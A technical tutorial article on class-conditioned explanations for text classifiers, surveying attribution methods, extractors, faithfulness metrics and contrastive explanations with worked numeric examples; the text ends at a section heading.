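# Class-conditioned explanations for text classifiers: extracting evidence for each label and testing what it shows

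## What a class-conditioned explanation is and what it might show

A text classifier assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed set, usually with a probability for each. For example, it might label film reviews as positive or negative, or news articles by topic. A class-conditioned explanation is a set of words or passages from the text, or a set of scores for its words, computed for one label. A different label can bring up different words. People want these explanations so that they can check a label without reading the whole text and find out how the classifier arrived at it.

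Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a short film review that both praises and complains: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A method that picks out the most important words, whatever label they favour, might return "interesting" and "disappointed" together. A reader can easily tell which label each of those words supports, but this is harder in real reviews. Those in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, average 774 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). If all the evidence in a text that long is highlighted the same way, the reader has to work out which label each passage supports. A per-class method returns separate evidence for each label. For the Iran review, it might return "interesting movie"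 for "positive" and the clause about the running time for "negative".

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, criticized the methods of their day for combining the evidence for and against a decision in one selection. The criticism still applied to much of the field when Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) repeated it in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. One of their two test sets consists of 954 paper titles and abstracts from invasion biology, labelled with which of ten hypotheses each paper addresses. Some papers address more than one, and a single extract cannot show which sentence belongs to which hypothesis. The other set consists of film reviews with one label each, and they concede that a model can get the best possible score on it without separate extracts for each class.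 Class-conditioned explanations are most needed when a text can have several labels, or when someone wants to see the evidence for a label the classifier did not choose.

### Extracts and attributions

An extract is the set of words or passages selected from the input as support for a label. Most papers call it a rationale, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue against that word because it suggests a human-like intent that the model may not have. The text is a sequence x = [x₁, …, xₗ], the selection is a mask m of zeros and ones of the same length, and the extract is r = [m₁x₁, …, mₗxₗ]. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) gives this definition for the standard two-part model, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016. In this model, a selector outputs the mask and a predictor classifies the masked text. The mask depends only on the text, so each text gets one extract.

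A class-conditioned extract is a function of the label as well as the text. Chang and colleagues write it as Z(t), defined for every label t in the set. They call the extract factual when t is the true label and counterfactual when t is any other label.

An attribution scores each input word by how much it raises or lowers the model's output for a class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) write the attribution for a text x and a class c as e(x, c). They call a method class-dependent if e(x, c) differs from e(x, c′) for some pair of classes. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score words by measuring how the output changes when different words are removed, meet this definition, as do the common gradient-based methods. Keeping only the words above a cut-off, such as the top tenth, turns an attribution into an extract. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many words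 as human annotators marked on average in the dataset.

### Which label to ask about

The label for which a method seeks evidence is the conditioning label, and there are four ways to choose it.

The true label is available only for text that people have already labelled, which in practice means training and test data, so conditioning on it works for studying a dataset but not for new text. It also gives the method the correct answer, so the extract can make the label look more probable than the full text does, a fault known as label leakage.

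A deployed system can condition an explanation on the label it predicts. But the prediction is itself computed from the text, so, as Jethani and colleagues point out, an attribution for the predicted label is a function of the text alone and, by their definition, is no longer class-dependent. The reader gets one extract per text, chosen to support the predicted label. If the classifier is wrong, the extract supports the wrong label, perhaps persuasively.

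Extracting evidence for every label in turn restores the comparison. The method of Chang and colleagues needs true labels during training, but afterwards it can search for support for any label, so nobody needs to know which one is correct. Because the method is built to find support for whatever label it is given, it will tend to return something. The existence of an extract for "negative" is therefore weak evidence that the review contains a complaint.

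The remaining choice is to explain the same label for every input. A hospital might ask which words in each discharge summary point towards readmission, whatever the classifier predicts for the patient, so that the answers are comparable across patients. With only two labels, signed scores for one label also give the evidence for the other, because the two probabilities sum to one and a word that raises the probability of "positive" by 0.1 lowers that of "negative" by 0.1. An extract that keeps only the highest-scoring words omits the evidence for the other label. With three or more labels, even signed scores for one label don't show how a word affects each of the others.

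### Evidence and explanation

These choices don't determine what the extracted words are useful for. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two aims that earlier work had conflated. Evidence lets a user quickly verify a prediction. It is a property of the task, so people can mark it and researchers can compare a method's output with their marks. An explanation is meant to give the reasons behind a prediction. It is specific to one model, and no human marks can serve as the right answer.

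Their example is the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." In a large collection of IMDb film reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films. No expert would mark "horror" as the reason this review is negative; they would presumably mark "lacks cohesion". But if a classifier has learned to lower its score when "horror" appears, an explanation of the classifier would be wrong to leave the word out.

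The case comes from an experiment in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Simple linear classifiers weighted some words heavily towards "negative", including "horror", "script", "minutes" and "jesus", but the workers never edited these four. Kaushik and colleagues call such links spurious, meaning that they arise from confounding (for instance, a common cause) rather than from a causal path between the feature and the label.

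How much a spurious link hurts accuracy depends on the classifier. A linear support vector machine trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews but 51.0%, about the level of guessing, on the rewritten ones. BERT, a much larger network already trained on general text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on originals and rewrites together raised the support vector machine's score on the rewrites to 87.3%, because each horror review then appeared once under each label with the word "horror" intact, so the word no longer helped predict the label. One therefore has to test whether a given classifier relies on "horror".

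Extracting evidence for each class does not remove the problem. A method that looks for words associated with "negative" may well select "horror" because the word is correlated with that label in the data.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and two formulas

Two properties correspond roughly to the two aims. An extract is plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark as evidence, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on. Definitions of faithfulness vary. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also requires a faithful interpretation to reflect the model's true reasoning process. Much confusion comes from papers that measure dependence and then describe it as reasoning.

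The same paper explains why human approval cannot establish faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would be chosen at random and would not show how the classifier reached its predictions.

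Measurements on real models also show that one method can beat another on plausibility but do worse on faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to score the words of film reviews for a single classifier. Attention weights, which the network uses internally to combine words, agreed with human marks better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure of how well the scores rank the marked words above the rest). Random scores got 0.259, so LIME was barely above chance. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, reports a positive correlation between the two properties for explanations that language models write in sentences. It used another language model to judge plausibility and includes a warning about the small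 sample.

The drop in confidence is one of two standard measures. Let m(x)_c be the probability that the classifier gives to class c on the full text x, let r be the extract, and let x∖r be the text with the extract removed. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_c − m(x∖r)_c

sufficiency = m(x)_c − m(r)_c

High comprehensiveness means the classifier loses confidence when the extract is removed. A negative value means it becomes more confident, which would be odd if the extract were the reason for the prediction. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means the extract alone yields nearly the same probability as the full text.

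DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the predicted class, but the same subtractions work for any label, though the results need careful reading. Suppose, in an invented example, that a classifier gives the review about Iran 0.80 for "positive" and 0.20 for "negative". Removing the positive extract lowers "positive" to 0.35, a comprehensiveness of 0.45. Removing the negative extract lowers "negative" to 0.05, a comprehensiveness of 0.15. The second score is low partly because a probability cannot fall below zero, so the negative extract could have scored at most 0.20. If the classifier then reads the negative extract alone and returns 0.90 for "negative", sufficiency is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. Low sufficiency values are usually taken as good, but this one is a sign of label leakage, because the extract makes the label look far more probable than the full review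 does.

### Three claims an extract might support

Given an extract for some label, a reader could draw any of these conclusions from it:

1. The support claim: the text contains support for the label.
2. The dependence claim: the classifier's output depends on these words.
3. The process claim: these words show how the classifier reached its decision.

They assert progressively more about the classifier. They are not nested, however. "Horror" can satisfy the dependence claim and fail the support claim.

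Testing the support claim requires human judgments but no access to the classifier. One can compare the extract with text that people have marked as evidence, or check whether readers given the extract arrive at the label. The marks in ERASER support the reference label of each text, so there is nothing to compare with an extract for a rival label. Reader tests need a baseline. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), readers who saw only unbroken passages extracted by the paper's best system labelled 92% of 100 film reviews correctly, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length.

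The extract also has to support the label when read in context. Pruthi and colleagues trained an extractor on human-marked evidence, with the label as an input, and show its output for a review of a comedy. For "negative", it picked out "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring". Those words are in the review, but the reviewer is reporting the consensus of newspaper critics and goes on to reject it. The words fit the label but are not this reviewer's reason for it. I would count the claim that the extract supports the label as false here, though a token-by-token comparison with an annotator's marks might not reveal the error.

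Testing whether the classifier depends on an extract requires removing the extract, or keeping only the extract, and recording how the probability of the conditioning label changes. Random extracts of the same length should serve as a comparison. The result still rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on interpretable systems, note that erasure tests assume that the parts of a text contribute independently, which is often untrue of language. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" changes what "good" contributes. They prefer to assess degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

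Instead of testing whether a prediction depends on the extracted words, one can build a predictor that sees only those words. Jain and colleagues train one model to score the words in a text, keep only the top-scoring ones, and train a separate predictor on them alone. This guarantees that the predictor uses only the extract, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the model that supplied the scores, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use.

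It does not establish the process claim either. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor chose a passage, and that it is unclear how the predictor uses it. In the review about Iran, suppose the selector in a two-part model picks "negative" because of the word "Iran", but passes on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label. The predictor did depend on "disappointed", because it received nothing else, and a human reader would find that word a good reason for the label. But the label from the model as a whole came from "Iran", which is not in the extract.

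Proving the process claim therefore requires tracing the computation between the words and the output, including the computation that selected the words. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses one suitable technique, activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Input tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot prove the claim, because two different computations can respond to the same deletion in the same way.

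How much proof an explanation needs depends on its use. Someone checking the label on a film review often needs only the support claim. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier attended to the wrong part of the text needs the dependence claim. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst outcome in this case.

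## Computing word importance for each class from a finished classifier

A trained classifier gives an output for every label. To find the evidence for any one label, users can measure how each word of the text affects that label's output. These methods don't change the classifier, so they suit people who already use one and can't retrain it.

An invented classifier of film reviews uses five words, with weights of +1.6 for "clever", +1.2 for "enjoyable", −1.4 for "dull", −0.9 for "cumbersome" and −0.6 for "horror". It is linear, so it scores a review by adding up one weight for each of these words that occurs, and it has no bias (a constant added to every score). A review containing all five words has a score s of −0.1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns this into a probability of 0.475 for "positive", leaving 0.525 for "negative".

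| Word | Attribution for "positive" | Attribution for "negative" | Size without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | +1.6 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| enjoyable | +1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| horror | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| cumbersome | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| dull | −1.4 | +1.4 | 1.4 |

The top two words for "positive" are "clever" and "enjoyable". For "negative" they are "dull" and "cumbersome". "Horror" also counts towards "negative" but ranks below these two.

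As in any two-class model with a single score, the attributions for "negative" are those for "positive" with the sign reversed. The "positive" extract takes the top of one list and the "negative" extract takes the bottom. Both come from a single analysis, though a reader who sees them together might think there were two.

An extract with a fixed number of words can also include words that count against its label. A developer who asks for three words for "positive" gets "horror" as the third, because its score of −0.6 is the next highest. Keeping only words that score above zero prevents this.

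### How the class enters each calculation

Let f_c(x) be the classifier's output for class c on text x, either the raw score or the probability. Gradient methods differentiate f_c(x) with respect to the input. A network represents each word as an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so the derivative also has several hundred numbers per word, which have to be reduced to one. Taking their norm (their overall size) loses the sign. In a two-class model with one output score, the norms are the same for both labels, so the extract in the example would be "clever" and "dull" for either label. The gradient × input method keeps the sign by multiplying the gradient by the embedding and adding up the products.

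A gradient only describes how f_c changes with tiny changes to the current text. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient of f_c at many points between an uninformative input and the real text, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. Jethani and colleagues write out the formulas for several gradient methods, and in each one the class determines only which output to differentiate.

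Keeping the sign of the gradients helps some attribution methods but not others. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compares attribution methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews. It reduces the gradients by norm, which discards the sign, and by sum, which keeps it, and reverses the sign of the sum when the target is label 0. Using the sum instead of the norm raised comprehensiveness from 0.274 to 0.528 for integrated gradients but lowered it from 0.287 to 0.246 for plain gradients. This suggests that the sign of a gradient taken at a single point is not very reliable in a network like BERT.

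Occlusion needs no gradients. It scores word i for class c as f_c(x) minus f_c of the text without word i. If f_c is the raw score of a linear model and absent words are set to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all return the word's weight, so the table applies to all three. They can disagree when words interact. Because occlusion removes one word at a time, it misses words when another word in the text provides the same evidence.

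LIME and Shapley values use texts with many words missing at once. LIME makes copies of the text with random words removed, records f_c for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts f_c from which words remain. Copies closer to the original count for more, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. A word's Shapley value is the average change in f_c when one adds the word to the text, over all the orders in which the words could arrive. SHAP can compute it with a fit much like LIME's. As Jethani and colleagues set it out, both methods choose the attributions φᵢ that minimise

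the weighted average of (f_c(x_s) − b_c − Σᵢ sᵢφᵢ)²

over the copies x_s. Here sᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if not, and b_c is the base rate of class c. SHAP uses a particular weighting of the copies, and LIME adds a penalty on complicated solutions. The class enters only through f_c and b_c. With two classes, switching the label reverses the sign of f_c − b_c for every copy, so every φᵢ reverses too. The reversal is exact only if both runs use the same copies, so one should fix the random seed before comparing labels.

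The scores also depend on the number of copies. Brinner and Zarrieß ran LIME with 50 copies per text on inputs of up to 510 tokens. Fifty results cannot determine a separate coefficient for each of several hundred words, and scores from such a small sample will vary from run to run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this instability as a common failure of LIME and of the version of SHAP that fits a linear model to sampled copies.

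### Searching for a mask

Instead of scoring words, one can search for the part of the text that the classifier finds most indicative of the chosen label. Brinner and Zarrieß call their method for this MaRC. Each word i has a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, a value of 0 replaces it with the filler token that pads short texts to a standard length, and values in between blend the two embeddings. Over hundreds of steps, gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

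−L(kept, c) + L(rest, c) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

where L is the log probability of class c, "kept" is the text under the mask, and "rest" is the reverse, with the kept words blanked out and the others restored. The first term pushes the search towards words that make the label probable. The second pushes it to leave no evidence for the label behind. When Brinner and Zarrieß dropped the second term, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304, because the search then settled for the smallest set of words that was enough for the label.

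The length penalty is the square of the average mask value. In the five-word review, with Brinner and Zarrieß's weight of 1 on this penalty and no smoothing, the best mask for "positive" keeps "clever" and "enjoyable". The best mask for "negative" keeps "dull", "cumbersome" and "horror", because a mask can keep any number of words and each of these three contributes more to "negative" than it adds to the penalty.

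Smoothing makes the extracts readable. The parameter behind each mask value also affects the neighbouring words, and the smoothness penalty favours spreading that effect widely, so the search tends to return phrases rather than scattered words. But a word may be included because of its neighbours, so its inclusion is weaker evidence that the classifier depends on it.

The choice of L affects which evidence the mask keeps. Class probabilities usually come from a softmax, which makes them sum to one, so the search can also raise the probability of c by hiding evidence for the other classes. The mask then keeps only the evidence that distinguishes c from them. Brinner and Zarrieß instead apply a logistic function to the raw score for c alone. This leaves the other classes out of the calculation, so the mask can keep all the evidence for c, including any that also supports another class. On a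 photograph of an animal, the softmax version kept only the head and tail, which the network used to distinguish that animal from the other classes. A mixture weighted nine to one towards the logistic version kept every part that indicated the class.

On film reviews, MaRC agreed with human marks better than the other methods did. Its mean average precision at ranking the marked words first was 0.469, compared with 0.448 for occlusion, 0.439 for Shapley values and 0.380 for LIME. Shapley values did much better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.728 against MaRC's 0.518. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to the similarity between how Shapley values and comprehensiveness are computed. They also chose MaRC's settings by how coherent its extracts looked, which favours plausibility. More importantly here, every method received the true label, so the comparison doesn't measure how well any of them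 finds evidence for a rival label. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text.

### A separate attention pattern for each label

Some classifiers compute per-label evidence as part of the prediction. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) presents one called CAML, which assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The data include about 8,900 codes. An average summary has 1,485 tokens and nearly 16 codes, so one extract for the whole document would be of little use.

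CAML works in four steps:

1. A convolutional layer turns each short window of words, n, into a vector hₙ. All labels share these vectors.
2. Each label ℓ has its own vector u_ℓ. The network multiplies it with every hₙ and applies a softmax across the document, which gives attention weights α_ℓₙ that are positive and sum to one.
3. The weighted sum v_ℓ = Σₙ α_ℓₙhₙ represents the document for that label.
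4. A second vector β_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ turn v_ℓ into a score, and a logistic function turns the score into the probability of the code.

The extract for a code is the passage with the highest attention weight. Because the weights sum to one for every label, every code has such a passage, including the thousands of codes that do not apply to the patient. The weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a passage raises or lowers the code's score. Apart from the constant, that score is the sum over windows of α_ℓₙ(β_ℓ·hₙ), where α_ℓₙ is the attention weight. The second factor can be negative, so the passage with the highest weight may lower the code's probability. Anyone with access to the model can compute the full product for each window and choose the extract by that instead.

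Mullenbach and colleagues had a physician judge extracts for 100 predicted codes. CAML's extracts consisted of the four most attended words and five words of context on either side. The physician selected 46 of them as informative and 22 as highly informative. A simple baseline that picked the four words most similar to the code's official description had 48 extracts selected as informative and 20 as highly informative. The comparison slightly favored the baseline because the researchers excluded cases where it found no match, about 12% of the total. But the baseline didn't use the classifier, so ratings like these can support the support claim but not the dependence claim.

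The passages also varied in quality. For systolic heart failure, the attention selected a description of a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not find informative. A logistic regression model selected a passage that mentioned "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) places CAML in a wider dispute about attention. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention can misrepresent a model's reasoning, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such explanations are often plausible even when not faithful.

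### Why this label, and why not that one

With three or more classes, a word can raise the scores of two classes at once. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, by Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), uses the example of a biography of a dentist who works at a medical centre and specialises in oral surgery. Suppose a linear classifier with three professions has the following invented weights.

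| Word | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Dentist minus surgeon | Dentist minus accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical | +2.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| oral | +1.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| surgery | +0.8 | +1.9 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| Total | +4.6 | +4.2 | −1.5 | +0.4 | +6.1 |

"Medical" is the strongest word for the class "dentist", but it is also the strongest word for "surgeon", so it can't explain why the classifier chose "dentist" over "surgeon". "Oral" explains that choice, while "surgery" counts against it. "Medical" is the best explanation when the alternative is "accountant".

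The answer also depends on whether one explains the score or the probability. The softmax gives "dentist" 0.60, "surgeon" 0.40 and "accountant" about 0.001. Differentiating the log probability of "dentist" gives 0.00 for "medical", +0.60 for "oral" and −0.44 for "surgery". This gradient is the sum of the differences between "dentist" and each rival, weighted by the rival's probability, and here nearly all the weight falls on "surgeon". An attribution computed on probabilities, unlike one computed on raw scores, therefore includes a comparison, mostly with the strongest rival, but it doesn't show which rival that is.

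Contrastive methods compare a chosen class with a specified rival class. A typical network computes its class scores by multiplying its last internal vector, h, by one weight vector per class. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the rival's weight vector from that of the chosen class to get a direction u. The product u·h is positive exactly when the chosen class scores higher than the rival. Any part of h at right angles to u contributes equally to both scores, so they project h onto u and discard the rest.

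To score a word, they mask it, run the classifier again, and compute

δ = p_c/(p_c + p_r) − q_c/(q_c + q_r)

where p and q are the probabilities before and after masking, c is the chosen class and r is the rival. In the dentist example with "surgeon" as the rival, δ is 0 for "medical", 0.35 for "oral" and −0.22 for "surgery". Each fraction depends only on u·h, and the projection leaves u·h unchanged, so δ comes out the same with or without it. Someone who only wants to rank words can skip the linear algebra and compare the two sets of probabilities.

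Another approach is to keep the words fixed and rank the rival classes by how much those words matter against each. Jacovi and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicts one of 27 professions from a biography. When it predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns reduced the share of "paralegal" by 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the rival, but by only 0.03 points with "surgeon". About 90% of the paralegals in the data are women, and the classifier seems to have used signs of gender to separate two professions whose biographies are otherwise alike. An ordinary explanation of "paralegal" might have highlighted "she", but would not have shown which rival the word counted against.

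They found something similar in a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the classifier tends to predict "follows". The overlap mattered for choosing "follows" over "neither" (0.433) but hardly at all for choosing it over "contradicts" (0.006). The researchers could not mask word overlap, so they removed it from h with a method that finds only linear traces. A value near zero therefore means that the last layer did not use the overlap, though earlier layers may have.

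The subtraction also works with simpler methods. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied it to gradient norms, gradient × input and occlusion to explain language models, which choose the next word from tens of thousands. For occlusion, they measure how much removing a word changes the chosen output and subtract how much it changes the rival output. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and gradient × input without the subtraction usually assigns most of the importance to the last word before the prediction. With the subtraction, "dog" stands out when the rival is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking".

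Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what the model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. For occlusion, the contrastive version raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 64.6%, although the share of explanations that the students called useful rose from 46.5% to 64.9%. The benefit could be even smaller for a text classifier with only a few labels, because there are fewer distinctions to confuse.

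### When the scores mislead

Gradients and single deletions are local probes, and they become less accurate the further the text is from the requested class. Suppose a unit inside a network adds to the score for "negative" only when complaints outweigh praise. It computes max(0, 1.4 × dull − 1.6 × clever), where each word counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. In a review with both words, the unit outputs 0, and a small change to either word's value leaves it at 0. The gradient for "dull" through this unit is therefore zero, and deleting "dull" doesn't change the unit's output. "Dull" affects the unit only if "clever" is removed. When someone asks for the evidence for "negative" in a review that the classifier considers clearly positive, many units may be in this state, and real complaints can receive a score of zero.

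LIME and Shapley values can get around this if some of their copies lack "clever". Mask optimisation goes further, because the search moves towards inputs that the classifier assigns to the requested class. This is Brinner and Zarrieß's main argument for preferring it to probes at a single point or with fixed deletions. However, a text made largely of filler tokens is unlike ordinary training data, and networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß add noise and smoothing to limit the problem. Another remedy, described by Jethani and colleagues, is to train a second model on randomly masked texts and compute Shapley values from it. But the scores then explain the second model, which may not behave like the classifier in use.

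Another group of methods can give almost the same explanation whichever class is requested. They start from the output for a class and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, to the input. Many of the distribution rules keep only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long chain of such steps converges, under mild conditions, to the same pattern whatever the starting point. In a toy network with two units per layer, suppose each unit passes 0.6 of its relevance to the unit on the same side of the previous layer and 0.4 to the unit on the other side. If all the relevance starts on the left, for class A, the left-right split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. Starting on the right, for class B, gives almost the same split after three layers, 0.496 to 0.504.

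Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on image networks. For 200 photographs, they explained the true class and then a randomly chosen one, and compared the two maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Methods with the flaw, including several common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, scored very close to 1, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Of the methods with modified rules, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, passed all the tests. Ordinary gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not have this flaw. According to Sixt and colleagues, few people had noticed the flaw partly because the standard test images each contain only one kind of object. Film reviews that contain only praise would hide it in the same way. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*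 (2025) argues that maps of this kind represent the information that a network uses and are not scores for the inputs. If so, they might still be of some use, but not as evidence for a particular label.

Finally, some classes have no characteristic words. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained language models to sort ten-word sentences into two classes. In one experiment, each sentence's class depended on whether it contained "John" or "James". Layer-wise relevance propagation gave high scores only to the name, and the explanations were almost the same across 100 models trained with different random seeds. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the only sign of the second class was the absence of "John". The models still classified every sentence correctly, but the scores for that class were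 spread much more evenly across the words, and the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7.

A rule that keeps the top two words would still return two words for such a sentence. Occlusion and gradient × input have the same problem because they can only score words that occur. In a linear classifier, the decision would come from the bias, which isn't tied to any word. Running the classifier on an empty text is a rough check for this. If "negative" already gets a high probability, the lack of praise may account for much of the result, and an extract for "negative" won't show this.

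### Changing the label as a first check

The random-class test of Sixt and colleagues is easy to apply to text. For each text, preferably one with evidence for more than one label, it compares the extracts for two labels, computed with the same length and random seed. The overlap is the number of words that the two extracts share divided by the number of words that occur in either, so it is 1 for identical extracts and 0 for extracts with nothing in common. For two-word extracts from the five-word review, the overlap is 0 with signed scores and 1 with gradient norms.

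For methods that use random sampling, one should also repeat the calculation for the same label with a new seed. If two runs for "dentist" differ as much as a run for "dentist" differs from a run for "surgeon", the difference between the labels may be noise.

A high overlap can come from the classifier rather than from a fault in the method. In the profession example, the two-word extracts for "dentist" and "surgeon" have an overlap of one third because the classifier uses "medical" for both. When the check is repeated with contrastive scores, the overlap falls to 0, because only "oral" favours "dentist" over "surgeon" and only "surgery" favours "surgeon" over "dentist". If the overlap stays high with contrastive scores, the method is probably ignoring the label.

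Low overlap between the labels' word sets proves less than high overlap does. In a two-class model with one score, signed attributions pass automatically because the second class's attributions are the first's with the sign reversed. A program that picked words at random, with a different seed for each label, would also pass on any long text. The check can rule out a method that doesn't respond to the label, but passing it doesn't show that the classifier depends on the words the method returns.

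## Training an extractor on human-marked evidence and a label

An attribution method can score "horror" as highly as "lacks cohesion" if the classifier relies on both. To extract only the words that a person would accept as evidence, one can train a model on passages that people have marked. Marking is expensive, though, and most datasets have far more labels than marks. Pruthi and colleagues designed a method that learns from many labelled texts, only a few of which are marked. It takes the label as an input, so a user can request the evidence for any class.

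### Two ways to split the problem

Let x be a document, y its label, and e a sequence of zeros and ones showing which tokens an annotator marked. All n training documents have labels, but only m of them have marks. The model should make the observed labels and marks as probable as possible, which means maximising the product of p(y, e | x) over the documents. There are two ways to factor this probability:

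extract, then classify: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

classify, then extract: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Both factorisations are exact. Models with a selector and a predictor use the first and add the assumption that, given the extract, the label does not depend on the rest of the text. This turns p(y | x, e) into p(y | e). The second factorisation doesn't need this assumption. Its classifier reads the whole text, and its extractor receives the text and a label.

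The choice matters most for documents without marks. If e is unknown, one has to sum over every possible e. In the second factorisation the sum is easy:

Σₑ p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(y | x) · Σₑ p(e | x, y) = p(y | x)

The probabilities of all possible extracts add up to one, so the extraction term disappears and the document still trains the classifier. In the first factorisation the sum is Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | e), which does not simplify. A review of 600 words has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible extracts, too many to add up one by one. Extract-then-classify models that need marks can therefore train on only the m marked documents. Others train on all n documents by sampling extracts or choosing them with a rule of thumb, such as taking the words that receive the most attention.

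### The classifier and the tagger

Pruthi and colleagues use BERT for p(y | x). It computes a vector for each token that depends on the whole text, and it predicts the label from the vector of an extra token at the start. For p(e | x, y) they use a linear-chain conditional random field (CRF), a standard model for tagging sequences. It scores every possible sequence of tags, where 1 means evidence and 0 means no evidence:

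p(e | x, y) = (1/Z) · exp( Σₜ Σₖ φₖ fₖ(eₜ, eₜ₋₁, xₜ, y) )

Here t runs over the tokens, the fₖ are features, the φₖ are learned weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Emission features describe a single token, using either its BERT vector or the attention it receives in BERT's last layer from the extra token. Transition features describe pairs of neighbouring tags, which lets the model learn that evidence usually comes in phrases.

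To make the extract depend on the label, they duplicate the emission features. With two classes, each fₖ becomes a pair:

f′₂ₖ = fₖ if y = 0, and 0 otherwise

f′₂ₖ₊₁ = fₖ if y = 1, and 0 otherwise

Each feature then has one weight for class 0 and another for class 1, and the label determines which one applies. The transition weights are the same for both classes.

Suppose that tagging "clever" as evidence scores +2 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative", while tagging "script" as evidence scores −0.5 for either label. Suppose also that two neighbouring words with the same tag add 1 to the score. The CRF can tag the phrase "clever script" in four ways.

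| Words tagged as evidence | Score for "positive" | Probability | Score for "negative" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever, script | 2.5 | 0.53 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| clever | 2.0 | 0.32 | −1.0 | 0.09 |
| script | −0.5 | 0.03 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| neither | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

The extract for "positive" is the whole phrase, and the extract for "negative" is empty. "Script" is in the "positive" extract only because it is next to "clever".

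Duplicating the features reduces the training data for each set of weights, because the weights for a class are trained only on marked documents with that label. With 1,200 marked reviews split evenly between two classes, each set is trained on 600. With thousands of labels, as in hospital coding, most classes would have few marked documents or none.

BERT and the CRF train together and share BERT's parameters. In training, the CRF receives the true label. For new texts, it receives the label BERT predicts, without the probability. The CRF therefore uses the same weights for a review that gets 0.51 for "positive" as for one that gets 0.99, but switches to the weights for the other label if the 0.51 drops to 0.49. On borderline texts, a small change in the classifier's output can change the extract a lot.

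### How well the extracts match the marks

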